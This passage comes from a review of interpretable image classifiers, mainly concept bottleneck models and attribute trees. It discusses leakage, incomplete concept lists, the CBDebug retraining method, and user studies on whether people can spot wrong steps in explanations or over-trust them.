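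The simplest first check on an existing model is to round its probabilities to yes or no and see how many labels change. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such rounding an ad hoc bottleneck. Rounding does discard some legitimate information, such as the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, so a drop in accuracy is a reason to investigate leakage rather than a measurement of it. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that such a drop can also mean the list needs different or more precise concepts.

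### Two classes with the same attributes

Ragkousis and Parbhoo simulated an incomplete attribute list by keeping only 45 of the 112 usual CUB attributes. The tree then sent Red-bellied and Red-headed Woodpeckers to the same leaf, because none of the listed attributes distinguished them. If the leaf held 30 photographs of one species and 20 of the other, the tree would give all 50 the more common label. It would mislabel the other 20, and a search of their paths would find no wrong step.

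When they allowed the tree to use probabilities, it separated the two species by the attribute "solid breast pattern". Red-bellied Woodpeckers usually got a probability below 70%, and Red-headed Woodpeckers usually got a higher one. This counts as leakage by their definition, but it may reflect a real difference in how solid the birds' breasts look. A more precise question about the breast might make the distinction explicit.

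Verghese and colleagues state the general condition. A list of attributes *C* is incomplete for the class *Y* if

*H*(*Y* | *C*) > 0

that is, if the class is still uncertain when every listed attribute is known. For a tree, *C* should include only the attributes it actually uses.

Havasi and colleagues instead test whether the photograph could resolve the uncertainty. Their condition for a complete list is *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = 0, where *X* is the photograph, which means that the photograph adds no information about the class once the attributes are known. A list can pass this test and fail the first one if two species look identical in every photograph, because the class stays uncertain but no visible attribute could help. To check whether the list lacks a visible attribute, an engineer can train an ordinary network on only the photographs that reach the shared leaf. If the network separates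 the species in new photographs, an attribute is missing. If it doesn't, the difference may be invisible, or there may be too few photographs to learn it.

They also turn the condition into a completeness score:

completeness = *I*(*Y*; *C*) / *I*(*Y*; *C*, *X*)

Suppose four equally common species form two pairs, and the attributes identify the pair but not the species within it. The attributes then provide one of the two bits needed to identify the species. If the photographs provide both bits, the score is 0.5.

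On CUB, the score rose to 1 as Havasi and colleagues added attributes, and accuracy based on the true attribute values kept rising after that. They explain that the list can include facts that aren't visible in the photograph, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Such facts help a classifier that already has the list, but not one that has to work from the picture. The score of 1 also depends on using one list per species, because CUB's noisy labels for individual photographs identify the species much less reliably.

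In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that incomplete concept lists are normal, because labels are expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept a task will need. He argues that a strict ban on leakage makes models impractical, since they lose accuracy whenever something is missing from the list. He also notes that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list, whether it leaks or not. He therefore defends "benign" leakage, which supplies the missing information without making corrections less effective. Verghese and colleagues have since shown that his conditions for benign leakage don't rule out harmful corrections.

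Strictness can reduce accuracy considerably. With the shortened bird list, Ragkousis and Parbhoo's hard tree reached 46.5% accuracy, while a tree that could use the probabilities at every split reached 55.6%. But the hard tree is easier to debug. When it confuses the two woodpeckers, an analyst can see that they share a leaf and look for an attribute that distinguishes them. A leaky model may label both correctly, which hides the fact that the listed attributes don't explain the result. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's combined tree is a reasonable compromise because it confines leakage to marked splits, but in this test it was less than one percentage point more accurate than the hard tree.

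Engineers can look for missing attributes without examining individual mistakes. Before training, they can compare the classes' attribute lists and mark any pair of classes with identical lists. After training, they can collect the mislabelled photographs whose paths contain no wrong step and count how often the tree confuses each pair of classes. If the same pair keeps appearing, the tree probably lacks an attribute that separates them.

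### Faults that return with the next photograph

If a model uses water to recognise ducks, correcting "webbed feet" for one crow won't affect how it classifies the next crow. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) propose CBDebug, a method for repairing the whole model. A person first removes the concepts that the model shouldn't use, such as "beach" in a bird classifier. CBDebug then retrains the model so that it doesn't relearn the same shortcut.

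Removal alone can fail because other concepts may partly encode the removed one, or because the model may have depended on it so heavily that little useful remains. Ordinary retraining can also fail because the training photographs still have the same bias. After Enouen and Galhotra removed the background concepts from one bird model and retrained it normally, "water" and "bamboo" appeared among its most important concepts.

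CBDebug works in three stages:

1. **Label.** The existing model scores every training photograph for the unwanted concepts, for example for how strongly "beach" is present. Nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.
2. **Reweight.** The method makes a second copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks the link between background and class. It then trains a small classifier to estimate the probability *η* that a given combination of background and class comes from the shuffled copy. Each photograph gets the weight *u* = *η*/(1 − *η*).
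3. **Augment.** The method mixes images of unwanted concepts into some photographs without changing their labels. Photographs with low weights are the most likely to be altered.

An invented training set of 100 photographs shows how the weights work:

| Group | Photographs | Expected after shuffling | *η* | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |
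| Waterbird on land | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 25 |
| Landbird on water | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 25 |
| Landbird on land | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |

After weighting, the background no longer predicts the class, but ten photographs account for half the total weight, which can make training unstable. Augmentation reduces this problem by adding variety. For example, it might blend bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water but leave a picture of a waterbird on land unchanged.

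Enouen and Galhotra tested two bottleneck models that don't need concept labels. PIP-Net learns image patches as concepts, while Post-hoc CBM scores concepts described in words. Six people marked the concepts to remove. The test collections, Waterbirds and MetaShift, have known spurious cues, so it is possible to measure accuracy separately for groups such as waterbirds on land. The table gives accuracy for the worst group, in per cent:

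| Model and collection | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | Reweighting without augmentation | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 55.6 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 87.3 | 89.3 |

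CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases, by between 4.8 and 26.1 percentage points. In the case with the largest gain, the model was still wrong on almost half of its worst group, and the results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Reweighting alone did slightly better in that case, so the evidence for adding augmentation comes from the other three.

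A language model can also choose the concepts to remove. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, removing the concepts it chose raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. That drop may be acceptable, but an engineer should know about it before replacing the original model.

Worst-group accuracy can also be used to check for this kind of fault. An engineer can label the test photographs by background, lighting or camera as well as by class, then compare error rates across these groups. Trees fitted to a model's errors make this comparison automatically. A correction that works should improve results on new photographs from the worst group, not only on the photograph that revealed the problem.

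Enouen and Galhotra accept that concept models learn shortcuts, but argue that models which discover their own concepts make the shortcuts "more explicit". When "beach", "harbor" and "lake" are among the main reasons for the label "waterbird", a person can recognise the problem and remove those concepts. An ordinary network may use the same backgrounds without listing them.

This defence is convincing for a model that can name the background, but a tree with questions only about the bird has no "beach" node to remove. Adding background questions to the tests, but not to the tree, would help because an engineer could then check whether each bird attribute depends on the background. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that this would work better for distinct cues, such as a tag, than for a blurred background.

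## Whether people can find the wrong step

An engineer who knows the true class can find the first wrong step with a few lines of code. Someone who relies on the classifier for an answer usually doesn't know the true class, so they have to compare the path with the picture and notice a mismatch. In most studies that tested this, people did little better than guessing. They did better when the attributes had names and were easy to see.

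### Picking out the mislabelled photograph

Wan and colleagues showed participants three photographs, two of which their neural-backed tree had classified correctly, and asked which was the wrong one. For each photograph, participants saw a path with probabilities, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)", but not the last decision or the label. Another version of the survey replaced the paths with heat maps and class probabilities. Each version collected 600 responses:

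| Explanation shown | Correct responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 237 | 39.5% |
| (Expected from guessing) | 200 | 33.3% |
| Heat map and class probabilities | 87 | 14.5% |

The researchers conclude that people recognise mistakes nearly three times better with the tree than with heat maps. But most of that advantage reflects how badly people did with the heat maps, where they gave 113 fewer correct responses than expected from guessing. With the tree's paths, they gave only 37 more than expected. If the responses were independent, chance would typically shift a score by about 12, so both differences are probably real.

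Wan and colleagues point out that a heat map usually highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. That would explain a score near 200 but not one of 87. Something in the maps or the probabilities must have made the mislabelled photographs look more convincing than the others.

The survey also made the tree look worse than it was. About 37% of the tree's errors occurred at the last decision, between two leaves, which participants couldn't see. (A balanced tree for ten classes has paths of three or four decisions, so this is slightly more than an equal share.) If the survey photographs had the same proportion of such errors, they would account for about 222 of the 600 responses, and participants who guessed would have got about 74 of those right. That would leave 163 correct responses out of 378 for errors on the visible part of the path, or 43%, which is still less than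 half.

Even the 43% may overstate how well people read paths. The nodes were named after categories rather than attributes, and participants only had to choose a photograph, not a step. They might have chosen it by looking for the lowest probability, without checking the path against the picture.

### Following a tree of image patches

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *HIVE*. They recruited 50 people on Mechanical Turk for each of 19 studies, several of them on ProtoTree, whose nodes test for an unnamed image patch. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The studies used bird photographs without the species names so that people would have to rely on the explanations.

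In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right:

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet (patches, no tree) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

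Participants accepted most of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoTree's explanations did the least to help them tell right from wrong.

Kim and colleagues then ran a version that used the tree, asking participants to select the first step they disagreed with. Participants scored 52.8%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing (*p* = 0.33). With 50 participants, the uncertainty range is about 47% to 58%, so there could be a small benefit but not a large one.

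The 50% baseline suggests that the score measures whether participants judged the whole prediction correctly, and that objecting to any step counted as rejecting it. Someone guessing which of up to ten steps was wrong would be right far less than half the time. So participants couldn't reliably tell which paths led to a wrong label, and the score doesn't measure whether those who rejected a wrong path picked the step that caused the error.

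Participants could follow the logic of a tree, scoring 86.5% when asked whether a simple example tree had made a correct prediction. But they couldn't judge ProtoTree's answers at the nodes. Their ratings of how closely a patch resembled the photograph were almost unrelated to the model's scores, with a correlation of 0.06.

Another task measured this difficulty by having people answer the last two nodes themselves, deciding whether each patch was present and so reaching one of four species. On photographs that ProtoTree had classified correctly, they reached the right species 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the two judgements were independent and equally hard, people got each one right about 58% of the time. At that rate, someone who checked a correct path of eight nodes without seeing the model's answers would disagree with the model on at least one node about 99%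 of the time. Yet people who did see the answers accepted two thirds of the correct predictions and nearly as many of the wrong ones, perhaps because they tended to defer to the model.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several parts of this design. It tested only two patch-based models, and those on only one collection of photographs. It relied on fine-grained ratings, which different people use in different ways. It used species labels to measure the quality of the patches, without evidence that participants could tell 200 species apart. The rectangle drawn around each patch can also include parts of the bird that the model ignored.

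The objection to ratings doesn't apply to a task in which people pick a step. The rectangles are a more serious problem, because participants may have judged the wrong part of the picture.

Davoodi and colleagues outlined the area that the model had responded to and asked people to choose between pairs of examples, with "both" and "none" as options. They tested seven methods on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and similar animals. People judged that 89.56% of ProtoTree's patches showed a relevant part of the object, but they judged only 34.97% of its matches between a patch and a new photograph to be similar. The best of the seven methods reached 42.98% on this second measure.

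More accurate outlines therefore didn't solve the problem. People could usually see what a patch showed, but not why the model had found it in another photograph. Davoodi and colleagues explain that these models are trained to separate classes, so a photograph only has to be closer to the patches of its own class than to those of other classes, even if it looks like neither. As a result, people will see unconvincing matches on correct paths as well as wrong ones, and can't use those matches to find a mistake.

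### Attributes that fit the picture

A named attribute avoids this problem because a person can look for black wings without comparing two photographs. Alaniz and colleagues ran a user study with named attributes on 600 CUB photographs. Participants saw a photograph and two sets of three attributes, each from a different model, and chose the set that fitted better or said that both fitted equally well. Icons and a sketch of a bird's anatomy explained the harder terms. Each comparison used 200 photographs:

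| First model | Second model | First fits better | Equal | Second fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingfisher model | Attribute network without a tree | 48.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary tree | Attribute network without a tree | 46.5% | 32.5% | 21.0% |
| Kingfisher model | Ordinary tree | 29.0% | 44.5% | 26.5% |

Both trees did clearly better than the network without a tree. The counts in the last row are 58 and 53 photographs, which is no real difference.

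Part of the trees' advantage may come from how the researchers chose the three attributes. For the network without a tree, they took the attributes with the most weight for the predicted species, even if those attributes weren't visible in the photograph. For the kingfisher model, they took the attributes that changed the class probabilities most.

The study measured plausibility, or how well the attributes seemed to describe the bird. The researchers didn't ask people whether the label was right or whether any of the attributes was wrong. For the female oriole, "no black crown" would fit the photograph even though that answer led to the wrong species. People could also prefer a set with two wrong attributes if the other set had three. To test whether people can find errors, the researchers would have to ask them to reject wrong labels or attributes and compare their choices with the correct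 answers.

### Correcting named attributes

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, did ask people to correct wrong attributes. In their bird study, 342 people decided whether each of ten birds was a Le Conte's Sparrow or a Savannah Sparrow, so guessing would give 50%. The model used six attributes, such as "striped chest" and "white throat", and was wrong about two of the ten birds. Four groups received different amounts of help:

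| Help from the model | All birds | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and attributes | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and attributes that people could change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the other two columns, and rounding could put them off by four or five points.

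Both groups that saw attributes did significantly better overall than the group without help, but not significantly better than the group that saw only the label. On the birds the model misclassified, no difference between groups was significant, and all three groups with help scored lower than the one without. The attributes seem to have helped people mainly to accept correct labels rather than to spot wrong ones.

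People were better at spotting wrong attributes. Those who could change attributes changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Of these 86 people, 30 never changed anything, so the others must have changed roughly half of the wrong attributes and 8% of the right ones.

Many of the changes could still be mistakes, because a model usually gets more attributes right than wrong. If one attribute in six were wrong, only about 57% of the changes at these rates would be corrections. Some changes were probably experiments, since the instructions invited participants to see how the label would change.

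Participants who made changes were 86% accurate overall and 65% accurate on the birds the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was significantly higher than the label-only group's, but only just (*p* = 0.049). They may simply have been more attentive. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because excluding inactive participants made no comparable difference in their other study.

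That study asked 363 people to judge whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using attributes such as "operational tone" and "time pressure". Participants changed 22% of the wrong attributes and 9% of the right ones, and making changes didn't improve their accuracy. Attribute names are most useful when people agree on what they mean, and the email attributes were harder to agree on. When two of the researchers labelled independently, they agreed on 74% of the labels for the emails, compared with 90% for the birds.

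Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, also found that people could notice wrong concepts without getting better results. In one experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards. Some participants could see and correct the facts behind the advice, such as the total value of their hand. Over time, they made fewer changes when the facts were right but kept making about two per hand when some were wrong. Showing the facts improved play compared with showing only the advice (*p* = 0.042), but correcting them did not significantly improve it further.

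These results favour named attributes over image patches. They don't show how much of the difference is due to the names, because no experiment compared the two on the same task. The sparrow study used two species and six attributes, while ProtoTree distinguishes 200 species with paths of up to ten steps. Bogani and colleagues also chose photographs that clearly showed all six attributes, and checked the labels by hand. People would probably find fewer of the wrong attributes on ordinary CUB photographs, where wings can be hidden and the labels describe the species rather than the individual bird.

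### Trusting an explanation too much

A path can also make people trust a classifier more than they should. In a second survey, Wan and colleagues blurred photographs so heavily that people named only 27.2% of them correctly without help. They showed people two conflicting predictions for each photograph, one from the tree with its path and one from an ordinary network with a heat map. Each model was right for 30% of the photographs, and both were wrong for the remaining 40%.

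Of the 600 answers, 52% followed the tree and 28% followed the network. The two models were equally accurate, so the extra trust in the tree, which Wan and colleagues describe as an improvement, was unjustified. But people didn't follow the tree blindly, since they were right 42.5% of the time, compared with 30% for someone who always followed the same model.

In a third survey, the tree and the network gave the same label, and participants chose which explanation to trust. Of the 374 people who preferred one, 65.9% chose the tree. For mislabelled photographs, the share was 73.5%. It might have been lower if the path had made people suspicious of the wrong label. Some people may have preferred the path because it let them see the mistake, but misplaced trust could produce the same result.

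Experts may have the same problem. Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model listed clinical signs such as "plaque" and "scale", and its diagnosis was right for 70% of the photographs. The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they changed none of the signs, and 65.6% of the time when they changed at least one.

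Furby and colleagues interpret the higher figure as over-trust and suggest that changing signs helped the doctors judge how reliable the model was. But doctors are more likely to change a sign when they already doubt the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern. Doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and those who made none 78.0%, so making changes had no clear benefit for their diagnoses.

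People may also fail to object when an explanation reveals a spurious cue. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated classifier that judged whether trespassers near a railway were in danger. It explained each decision with five images that it supposedly treated as similar to the original image. If all five shared the original's background, the classifier might have been relying on the background instead of the person. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could make the classifier less reliable on new images.

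The average rating was 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, not a significant difference. Forty participants' ratings for the two differed by less than five points, while 14 preferred the same background and five preferred a varied one by at least that much. Most people therefore saw the warning sign but didn't treat it as a fault. The images had no names attached, and an explicit "railway background: yes" might have been easier to question.

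Reviews of other research describe a similar pattern. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on predictions, even incorrect ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content.

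People also highly value explanations that don't help them. After the tasks in *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones, where a missed error would do the most harm.

One possible remedy is to require people to check the answer before they accept it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests making them answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" *SemTree* (2026) demonstrates a related approach with a tree that checks the text of product listings against advertising rules. In its example, a reviewer opens a node where the model's answer is "yes" with a probability of only 0.51. The reviewer changes the answer to "no", copies the phrase that supports the change, and runs the path again.

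In an attribute tree for birds, the reviewer could either mark the black wing in the photograph before changing the answer or choose "not visible". For the flying kingfisher, choosing "not visible" would show at once that the question couldn't be answered from the photograph. The *SemTree* example shows how such a correction works, but not how often reviewers would open the right node.
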